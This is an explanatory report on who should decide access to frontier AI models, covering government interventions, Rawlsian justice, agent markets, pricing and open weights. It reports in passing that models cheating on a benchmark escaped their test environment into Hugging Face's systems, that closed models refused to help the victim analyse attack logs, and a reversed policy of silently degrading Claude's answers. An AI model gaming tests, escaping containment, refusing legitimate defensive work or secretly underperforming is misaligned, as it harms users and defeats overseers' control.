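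On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) noted that OpenAI also said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. During those two weeks, a company without access couldn't know whether to complain to OpenAI or the White House.

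The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might make a company's decisions easier to check, but an audit of its controls doesn't give customers it has turned away a way to appeal.

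| Intervention | Authority | Published rule | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Request not to widen Mythos access** | No specific legal power | None | None, though Anthropic could have declined |
| **Pre-release framework** | Executive order | The order is public, but the test is classified and the framework unpublished | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| **Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | Export control law, on a new reading | None for AI models | A customer's lawsuit |
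| **Limited launch of GPT-5.6** | A request that OpenAI accepted | None | None announced |
| **White House Accord** | An agreement with the companies | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | None known for rejected customers |

### Competent and impartial?

Critics of these interventions doubted that the government was competent to make them. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had hired none of the experts they needed and were running an "almost vibes-based system".

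Others doubted that it was impartial. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, points out that a president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It has no evidence that anyone has done this, but nobody outside the government could rule it out, because the list and the rules are secret.

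The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions by either companies or governments keep control in a few hands, and that officials can use safety powers to discipline companies that displease them. It accepts that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, but favors putting the effort into making software easier to repair.

Lazar can accept nearly all of this. His limits on how people use power apply to elected governments too. The June order did poorly by those limits, which counts against that government's conduct but not against his theory. The order is more of a problem for anyone deciding who should control access now. Voters, who can't remove Anthropic's managers, can remove an administration whose choices they dislike, but only if they find out what it chose. A hospital gains very little if a secret list made by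 officials replaces one made by a company.

The Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute, critics with very different politics, both want Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. The Center would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it disclosed the decision and courts could review it. On the night it withdrew its models, Anthropic called for something similar, a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

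### May a company refuse the Pentagon?

The view that companies should defer to public bodies becomes awkward when the public body is the customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the freedom to put AI models to "all lawful use". Anthropic worried that this would in practice include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the essay *All Lawful Use*, and the two sides fell out. Within hours Hegseth and Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Anthropic's. Altman said he had guarantees against both uses, though observers doubted that these would offer much protection. Google accepted similar terms in the spring.

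The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under a federal procurement law, where the phrase means a risk that someone will sabotage or tamper with what the government buys. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision, and the two sides were still in court that summer.

Anyone who thinks that only public bodies may decide these matters must, it seems, side with the Pentagon against Anthropic. Voters elected the President, Congress decides which kinds of surveillance and force are lawful, and nobody elected Anthropic to add further limits. A company that writes such limits into its contracts is making some defence policy itself.

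But a law that permits something doesn't oblige anyone to help with it. Even where a state may lawfully execute prisoners with a certain drug, the manufacturer may refuse to sell it for that purpose. If legislators think the refusal does too much damage, they can pass a law to compel the sale. The manufacturer's duty would then come from an authorised body acting in public. The Pentagon's demand was a term in a negotiation, and Anthropic was free to turn it down.

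Lazar defines power as control that runs one way, which helps explain why someone can consistently defend Anthropic here and object to its choosing among hospitals. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours and then used the law against Anthropic, and no hospital could do either. The defence would weaken if the government came to depend on Anthropic, and there were signs of that by the spring. Transformer reported that NSA staff were testing Mythos and that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use it despite the designation.

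The government, for its part, is free to buy from someone else. Dropping a supplier because of its terms seems fair enough, but treating it as a potential saboteur for the same reason is much harder to defend, and Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious.

### What regulators may do

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to giving a public body the kind of power called for in Just Security. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must document what the models can do and reduce any serious risks to public health, safety or society. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 93 it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it may fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Compared with the June order, this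 power is well authorised, because legislators passed the law, anyone can read it and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

The Act's weakness, according to Just Security, is that neither it nor the guidance on it specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Companies still largely decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission can dispute their judgement afterwards, but has no agreed figure to hold them to.

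California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but don't allow regulators to stop a release or insist on particular safeguards. SB 53 sets its threshold at harms on the scale of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but a company whose model might cause such harm only has to report its precautions. The governor vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down.

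Legislators wrote all three laws to deal with companies that release too much. A hospital that Anthropic has turned away can't use any of them to have the decision reviewed. Among American texts, the June executive order comes closest to addressing the hospital's problem. It tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital that got no help would have nobody to appeal to, as was the case with Anthropic in April.

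## The view that people are owed access

A rural hospital that could appeal a refusal of access would still need grounds for its appeal. If its director argued that the refusal was unjust, and not merely that the officials had broken their own rules, she would be assuming that a just society makes sure people have access to powerful AI.

### Rawls on what people need whatever they want

Rawls gave the most influential account of what those things are. He asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would occupy. Someone behind the veil can't know whether she will want to run a business or join a convent, but she can know that some things will be useful to her either way. Rawls calls these things primary goods. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), they are the basic rights and liberties, freedom of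 movement and of occupation, the powers that come with positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. People can judge who has fewer of them without measuring anyone's happiness.

Rawls thinks people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then accept social and economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefited the least advantaged as much as possible. Under this last condition, called the difference principle, surgeons may earn more than cleaners if, for example, higher pay attracts enough good surgeons to leave the poorest people better off than they would be under any other pay scale.

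These principles govern what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economic organisation. They leave people fairly free in their private dealings, and a developer's choice of customers looks at first like one of these.

### Gabriel's extension to AI

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google's DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI has become part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society. Algorithms help courts decide who gets bail, welfare agencies decide who gets support, and lenders decide who gets a mortgage. These systems greatly affect people's life chances, which is one of Rawls's reasons for applying his principles of justice to the basic structure. His other reason is that many separate bargains, each freely made, can leave some people so poor that they have to accept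 whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions have to correct for this over time, and Gabriel thinks AI systems now help do this.

Gabriel concludes that a company can't justify using AI in public roles by its private goals alone. It needs reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. The difference principle requires a system to do as much for the worst off as any alternative design would, so leaving them a little better off than before isn't enough. Gabriel also rejects the idea that companies may build what they like as long as the government taxes them and compensates the losers, because money doesn't easily restore self-respect and some inequalities are easier to prevent than to repair.

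Most of his examples are systems that make decisions about people. Someone refused a mortgage wants the bank's model to treat her fairly, but probably does not want to use it herself. His essay therefore supports a claim to be treated fairly by AI much more directly than a claim to use it.

### Agents as all-purpose means

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), including Gabriel, come closer to arguing that people have a claim to access. They discuss AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks on someone's behalf. Income is a primary good because it helps people achieve almost any aim. An agent that can fill in a benefits form, negotiate rent and build a website may come to do the same, and its distribution would then be a matter of justice.

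A Rawlsian could answer that income is already on Rawls's list of primary goods, so a society that distributes income fairly can let people decide whether to buy AI agents. That answer works when price is the only obstacle, but it doesn't help a hospital that has the money and can't pass Anthropic's vetting.

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone has an agent at all. Quality covers the intelligence of the underlying model and the agent's speed, reliability, disposition and tools. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. A tenant disputing a rent increase might have no agent, a slow one that can't search court records, or a good one facing fifty that work for the landlord. These gaps compound, and two people with identical agents may still get different results because one gives better instructions.

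Earlier technologies also created inequality, but Sharp and colleagues think AI agents do so in two new ways, through delegation and direct competition. A landlord with a word processor still has to write each letter, while one with enough agents can have them argue with every tenant at once. If the tenants have agents too, the landlord's may bargain better.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this kind of competition on 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded their belongings without human help. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle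 sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

The Anthropic employees rated their deals as equally fair whichever model had acted for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people outside Anthropic are equally unaware when a weaker model puts them at a disadvantage, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody is losing out.

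However, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining with OpenAI's models and found that a more capable model didn't necessarily win the buyer a larger share, because the stronger model tended towards balanced deals. It is too early to say that the better agent usually wins. Sharp and colleagues also concede that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is any worse.

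### Equal shares, enough for everyone, or the worst off first

People who agree that justice requires access can mean different things. Some object to any difference between people's shares. Others object only when some people have too little, a view that *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who offered his "doctrine of sufficiency" as an alternative to economic equality. Others care most about how well the people with the least do, and the difference principle is a strict version of this view.

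These demands lead to different allocations when computing power is scarce. Suppose a town can run 1,000 hours of AI work a day. Ten heavy users are well-paid engineers who repair the software that everyone in town relies on, and they could use any number of hours. The other 90 people are poorer, light users who use AI for bills, forms and letters. For each light user, the first four hours a day are worth $3 an hour, the next two are worth $2 an hour, and any more are worth 25 cents an hour. The engineers' work also saves each light user $1 for every 90 hours the engineers get.

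Under equal access, everyone gets ten hours. If four hours is enough, 400 hours will give everyone enough, and the town may do as it likes with the other 600. If it sells them, the engineers will probably buy them all. To put the worst off first, the town has to compare what an extra hour brings them with what it costs them. Giving every light user one more hour takes 90 hours from the engineers, which costs each light user $1. A sixth hour is worth that because it brings each of them $2, but a seventh isn't.

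| | Each light user's hours | Each engineer's hours | Daily value to each light user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Equal access** | 10 | 10 | About $18 |
| **Enough for everyone, the rest sold** | 4 | 64 | About $19 |
| **Worst off first** | 6 | 46 | About $21 |

Everyone in the town is worse off under equal access than under the difference principle, which puts the worst off first. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of objection to equality the levelling-down objection. But the figures depend on what the engineers do. If they wrote advertisements that helped nobody else in town, the difference principle would give them no hours, and the light users would share all 1,000.

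The demand that everyone have enough access is the easiest to put into law. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called "universal basic agency", by analogy with universal basic income, in which every citizen would have a right to a certain level of help from AI agents. A government might run its own agent or subsidise private ones, and might legally require the agent to act only in its user's interest. That duty would matter to people on free plans, because Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI has been piloting advertisements shown to them. OpenAI says the advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

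It is harder to say what counts as enough when agents compete. In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 between Opus agents but $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer. Whether Haiku is good enough for a buyer therefore depends partly on which model the seller has. Taking the stronger model away from the seller might help the buyer in such a market, so the levelling-down objection has less force. Some supporters of agent markets have suggested a gentler remedy, which is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability.

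### Who has the strongest models

In late 2026 an ordinary American could buy a small amount of use of the strongest public models quite cheaply. ChatGPT has monthly plans at $8 and $20, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists further plans at $100, $200 and $500, and only the $500 plan includes the fastest version of OpenAI's Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI halved the usage allowance on the $200 plan from 30 October without cutting its price.

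Subscribers to OpenAI's $20 Plus plan got GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on the day of its release, 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Soon afterwards OpenAI corrected a billing mistake, and subscribers began to reach their Astra limits up to 40% faster. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* thought that heavy Codex users would reach the limits, but that people who only chat would be very unlikely to.

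Access to Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, depends on the subscriber's plan. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that since July Anthropic has included Fable in its expensive Max and Team Premium plans at about half the normal limits, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan have had to buy credits after a one-time gift of $100. Pro subscribers got Fable 5.2 without extra charge only in its launch week. Anthropic recommends its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most work, so many of them probably lose little.

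Richer people use some of these services more. Epoch AI, a research institute, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in March and April 2026. About 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with 60% of ChatGPT's, 37% of Meta AI's and 50% of all adults. The survey reached only 201 Claude users, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Price may not be the main reason, though, because most people who could easily afford the strongest models weren't buying them. The Decoder noted that only 6% of high earners used Claude and 44% used no AI at all.

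Card payments show a smaller gap. According to Consumer Edge, a commercial data firm, between 2.4% and 3.7% of consumers in each income group up to $150,000 were paying for an AI subscription in early 2026, compared with about 5% of those with higher incomes. The share had roughly doubled in every group within a year. These figures leave out subscriptions that employers buy, which may matter more than income. In a March Ipsos poll, a third of those who used AI for work had a service from their employer, and half relied entirely on free or personal plans.

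Ford and Ford (2026) ask whether the gap in AI use between American households comes from price or from education. Subsidies could fix only the first. If the gap comes mainly from education, free access to Astra would do little for the people who now use AI least, and they would have a stronger claim to teaching than to access.

### Falling prices

A sceptic about this view can argue that people are no more owed the best model now than they are owed this year's phone, because waiting is usually enough. In June Anthropic sold Fable 5 for less than half the price of Mythos Preview, The Decoder reported, and in November it sold Fable 5.2 for a fifth less than Fable 5. According to Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. Open models reach similar abilities some months later.

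Leicht, in *Cut Off*, replies that rivals don't compete using last year's models. Abilities like those of Mythos may be very cheap in a year, but by then attackers and competing firms may have something better. Leicht also thinks that access to the strongest models is close to zero-sum, because a developer needs scarce chips to serve each extra user, whereas a software company can sell another licence at almost no cost.

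Leicht expected the strongest models to become more expensive, but Anthropic's prices per token have so far fallen. Heavy users, however, buy more tokens than everyone else. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than 1,000 agents at once. If 1,000 Fable agents each read a million tokens and wrote 100,000, the job would cost $12,000 at list prices. That equals 50 years of a $20 monthly subscription and is far more than most people can afford.

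Leicht's reply is convincing for competitive uses, such as lawsuits, trading and computer security. It is weak for someone who wants help understanding a diagnosis, because other people's models don't make hers less useful. The claim to the strongest current model therefore covers fairly few cases, but the hospital's is one of them, because its attackers won't wait for prices to fall.

### Who has to provide it

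If people are owed access, someone must have a duty to provide it. Rawls's principles apply to a society's institutions taken together, so they don't directly give this duty to the developer, though it is the obvious candidate. A single company doesn't know who is worst off or what its customers already get from its rivals, so it can hardly be responsible for making the whole distribution fair. Gabriel gives developers a more modest role. He thinks that everyone's duty to support just institutions becomes, for those who create technology, a set of "duties of deployment". A developer with such duties would have to cooperate with a fair public scheme for sharing access and could not undermine it. It might also have the well-digger's duty to help someone in grave danger whom nobody else can help. Whether a developer that fails in these duties loses its right to choose its customers is a separate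 question.

The claimant's own state is better placed to provide access, because it can tax, buy computing power, subsidise subscriptions and pass laws. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, want states to make access a civil right. Like Furendal, they base their argument on the public's role in producing the knowledge that developers train on. They add that patents and copyrights expire so that knowledge eventually returns to everyone. But they think unlimited use would consume too much energy, at the expense of later generations, so the right they propose would involve rationing.

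States can also make access worse. Sharp and colleagues warn that heavy requirements might drive developers out of smaller countries, and that a government that backs a single provider may leave its citizens dependent on that provider. A state whose hospitals depend on a foreign developer may have no power over that developer. Its citizens would then need help from other states, which they would be owed only if duties to provide access extend across borders.

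### What patented medicines show

Governments have faced a similar claim over medicines. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, obliges most member countries to grant patents on drugs. But Article 31 lets a government license someone else to make a patented product without the owner's consent, which is called compulsory licensing. The applicant must normally have tried first to get a licence from the owner on reasonable terms, though a government may skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The owner must receive adequate payment and can ask a court or another independent authority to review the decision. The licence can't be exclusive and must be limited to the purpose it was granted for, and the product should mainly supply the home market.

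At Doha in 2001, with poor countries struggling to afford AIDS drugs, the member governments declared that each country may decide the grounds for such licences and what counts as an emergency. They also recognised that a licence does little for a country without drug factories, and in 2003 they agreed to let other countries make drugs for export to it. This is a modest example of states working together to meet a claim.

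In 2012, India's patent office granted a compulsory license for sorafenib, a cancer drug for which Bayer was charging about 280,000 rupees a month. The license let an Indian company, Natco, sell its own version for 8,800 rupees a month in return for a 6% royalty to Bayer. Bayer lost the right to refuse Natco, but it kept its patent, went on selling its own brand and could still sue anyone else who copied the drug.

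Nozick would object, since his medical researcher may refuse anyone. But the right to refuse is only one part of ownership, and a government can limit it while leaving the other parts in place. The precedent also bears on who has the duty, because Article 31 gives the power to act to the government. An Indian patient has no claim against Bayer under the article and has to persuade the government to use that power.

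A government could treat a hospital's request for Mythos in much the same way. The hospital would apply to Anthropic first, and if Anthropic refused without good reason, the government could order it to sell access at a fair price. The hospital would still have to meet security conditions.

The comparison is weaker on supply. A patent describes how to make the drug, so Natco needed little more than permission and a factory. Anthropic keeps its models' parameters secret, so permission to copy them would be useless without the file. The government would have to make Anthropic run the model for the hospital on its own scarce chips, which is a greater imposition than having to tolerate a competitor. To get the full equivalent of a generic drug, the government would have to make Anthropic hand over the model itself, and a court could not reverse a leak of the file.

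## The view that powerful models should be open to all

Moonshot, Z.ai and other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models without asking the developer. Some people think the most capable models should be available to everyone in roughly this way, so that neither a company nor a government decides who may use them. Nobody could then refuse a hospital access, for example, so it would have no need to appeal.

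### Dependence on a gatekeeper

The main argument for this view is that controlling access gives developers power over the people who depend on their models, even if they choose well whom to admit. Whoever grants access can give it to friends first or withdraw it from critics. A hospital that builds its security around Mythos has to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if Anthropic always treats it well, and its director may hesitate to criticise the company in public. Lazar worries about the same kind of power, but he wants the public to authorise whoever holds it, while supporters of open models would rather nobody held it.

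In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. But he thinks fear of such misuse has made people too ready to accept that a few companies should decide who may do frontier research and what kind. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make Claude's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a rival model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

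The reversal shows that gatekeepers sometimes respond to criticism. But people can only criticise what they know about, and a user would have had trouble noticing this policy at work.

Two events of the summer illustrate the point about dependence better than Konwinski's example. In June the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including those not suspected of anything. People running downloaded models kept their access. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

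Nobody had judged Hugging Face untrustworthy, but the safeguards presumably couldn't tell a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. A programme for vetted defenders might have solved this, but only if the company had joined before the attack. Anthropic now aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days, but a company under attack may need access sooner.

### What supporters ask for

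On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and protect customers from being locked in to one provider. On security, they say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

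The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help researchers and startups get computing power. They don't ask any company to publish its strongest model. Google and OpenAI signed and still keep most of their models closed, and eight of the eleven outside organisations that joined Project Glasswing at its launch also signed. The letter defends a developer's freedom to publish its models, so a company could sign it and still refuse a hospital access without contradicting itself.

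Commercial interest explains some of the enthusiasm for open models. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, as Axios points out, and Anthropic, which didn't sign, earns its money from models that only it can supply. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't refute them.

Konwinski also doesn't demand that everything be open. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic funding and enough computing power for leading researchers to work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies. Its managers would have to choose which researchers could use its computers, so it would have gatekeepers too, though they might answer to the public.

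A law making every developer publish its models would go much further, and its supporters would have to answer Hedoin's doubt about who would pay to build them. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British research institute, takes a middle position, arguing that governments should treat decentralising AI power as a goal in itself, like preventing monopolies, and pay for public alternatives to the companies' models.

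### What a developer gives up by publishing

Anthropic can screen Fable's users only because their requests pass through its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, and the developer sees none of those requests. The developer's training may still make the model refuse some requests, but a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing.

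A developer can't undo the publication of a model. As Shevlane explains, someone who has given information away can't take it back if it turns out to be more harmful than expected, and the people who received it can pass it on. Deleting the original download page would leave every copy working. Dario Amodei makes this argument against publishing very capable models, and the signatories of the open letter concede the facts behind it. According to The Decoder, AISI says that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

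Publishing a model can't be undone, which is a good reason to hesitate. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later if the fears prove exaggerated. But irreversibility also makes a downloaded model valuable to a hospital that fears losing access. If Anthropic promised never to cut the hospital off, the hospital would still depend on Anthropic keeping its word and the government letting it do so. With its own copy, the hospital wouldn't depend on either. A developer can't give the hospital that security and also keep the ability to take the model away from an attacker, because both would have the same file.

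The security also covers only the model the hospital already has, because companies have no obligation to publish their next one. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, according to *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026), and the company switched to open weights after a poor reception. Governments can also intervene. In October China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, The Indian Express reported. Companies and governments could therefore cut off the new open models a hospital needs to keep up with its attackers, though several companies would have to stop publishing to end the supply completely.

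### Hardware, skill and money

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which supports open models, describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as open but says most people who have it cannot run it. The model takes up 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

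Most hospitals would therefore rent a model like K3 from a company that hosts it, which is still better than depending on the developer. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. A hospital that had a dispute with one host could move to another and keep the same model, which no Claude customer can do if Anthropic itself closes the account.

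Tim Scott (2026), writing in Truthout, thinks this independence is limited. Training and running AI at scale still depends on Nvidia's chips and on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which signed the open letter. Big organisations also have the private data and specialists needed to adapt a model, which most individuals lack. In his view, publishing weights gives people a corporate product without giving them ownership or a say in how anyone uses it. He is right that they get no say in its use, but hospitals mostly want a working product that nobody can take away.

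### Using AI and governing it

Supporters often say that open models democratise AI, which could mean either wide use of the technology or collective influence over how developers build and release it. Shevlane separates these two goals. Publishing a model achieves wide use but can defeat collective control, because a decision about who should have the model has little effect once everyone has it.

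*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that companies call democratisation: wider use, wider participation in development, a fairer distribution of profits, and shared control over decisions. Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion, had the motto "AI by the people, for the people", but it offered only the first two. Its chief executive objected to an unelected body controlling the most powerful technology in the world, but Stability AI was also unelected when it published Stable Diffusion.

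Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. It would greatly benefit fairly few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new poisons. Suppose a country picks 1,000 citizens by lot to decide who should have such a tool, and 800 of them want to limit it to vetted laboratories. If only one developer has the tool and runs it on its own computers, it can do as they ask. But if any developer anywhere has published an equally good tool, nobody can carry out the decision. If the citizens voted to publish the tool instead, a reluctant developer could delay publication, but legislators could later compel it.

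Konwinski's complaint also applies to the companies he would like to encourage. When Moonshot published K3, it decided alone that everyone with enough hardware should have it, including people who might attack hospitals. The patients had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's choice of partners. Moonshot can rightly answer that publishing K3 gives it no control over anybody, so nobody has to please it, and the objection about dependence doesn't apply. But people can also object to being exposed to a risk without being asked, and that objection applies more to Moonshot than to Anthropic.

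Seger and colleagues conclude that shared control takes precedence over wide access, and that access has no moral value of its own. The second claim seems too strong, since a person's freedom to use a helpful tool is surely worth something even before a majority approves of it. They are more persuasive in arguing that a decision to make a model available to everyone isn't democratic just because everyone gets access.

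Defenders of openness can best reply that the democratic body in the example hardly exists. In 2026 the alternatives to publishing a model were a company's own rules and a government framework that officials wouldn't release. Someone could reasonably prefer open models to both of these and still prefer a fair public process to open models.

### How far open models are behind

Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. The researcher Sebastian Raschka found that major open models came out about two to six months after a publicly available closed model had reached the same score, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index he used,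 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

The real gap between open and closed models is probably wider than Raschka estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka's method also leaves out closed models that the public can't use, which are the ones at issue in a dispute about exclusion.

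Even a model that is well behind can be dangerous, though. When CAISI and AISI tested K3 in July, it completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a test of 41 known flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. But K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had done that before Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of July anyone with the hardware could download a model that sometimes succeeded.

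Chinese developers have started to restrict what they release. Z.ai delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of its hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated environments in which the model practised. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test by 9.5 points, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

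Moonshot still made a choice for everyone by deciding that nobody would get a certain skill from K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic decides who gets such a skill. A hospital that wanted the missing skill had no higher access tier to apply for, although anyone with the data and expertise could try to train it back in.

### Open models with conditions

Some publishers also limit how people may use the weights. Companies may use Moonshot's K3 internally without paying, but one that sells cloud access to it and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Zhou Yixiao (2026) explains in the Chinese business publication Huxiu that the threshold counts the whole company's revenue, so a startup that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models is exempt, while a large cloud company that has just begun to offer K3 is not. Moonshot asks for up to 30% of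 the revenue, according to a person cited in The Indian Express' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*. DeepSeek published V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which has no such condition.

Under Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, as noze's *GLM-5.3* describes it, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months must pass a security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, so it could hold up Amazon or Microsoft for reasons that no outsider can check. Open weights are supposed to remove that kind of power. The review requirement also applies to the hosts best able to detect misuse, while smaller hosts need no review and a criminal with his own hardware can ignore the licence.

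Neither licence stops a hospital from running the model itself or renting it from a host that meets the terms. But the commercial agreements give governments something to regulate. When K3 came out, the American government was already considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models, and *Kimi's Tightrope* warns that Moonshot's need for revenue exposes it to a new risk. Officials can forbid an American cloud company to sign a contract with Moonshot much more easily than they can stop people from copying a file.

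### When publishing is safe enough

The case for publishing a model is strongest when attackers could easily get something as good elsewhere, because the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release adds to what would have happened anyway, is then small. By October, GLM-5.3 had roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had in March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview now would therefore probably add little danger. Anthropic could still refuse because it owns the model, but preventing harm would no longer be a strong reason to do so.

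Good defences also reduce the risk. Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do in the period after Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix but before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla can respond by shortening this period. A hospital that installs updates months late is exposed for much longer, and it wouldn't install them any sooner if it had its own copy of GLM-5.3.

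Publishing a model is hardest to defend when it is the first with a dangerous new ability, especially if people can't quickly repair the weakness it exploits. Software makers can fix a flaw in days if they have the staff, but developing a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer. If a developer learned a month after publishing a model that the model could guide an amateur through making such a virus, it could warn governments and ask people to delete their copies, but the people it had most reason to worry about would keep theirs.

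## Whether refusing access is an exercise of authority

The arguments for public authorisation and for open models both depend on the claim that a developer has power over the people it turns away, which a developer can deny. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it also gave money to open-source security organisations, and it needed nobody's permission to choose which ones. If choosing who gets access to Mythos is like choosing who gets a donation, the question of legitimacy hardly arises. If it is more like governing, Anthropic owes a justification to the people it governs.

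### The gift exception

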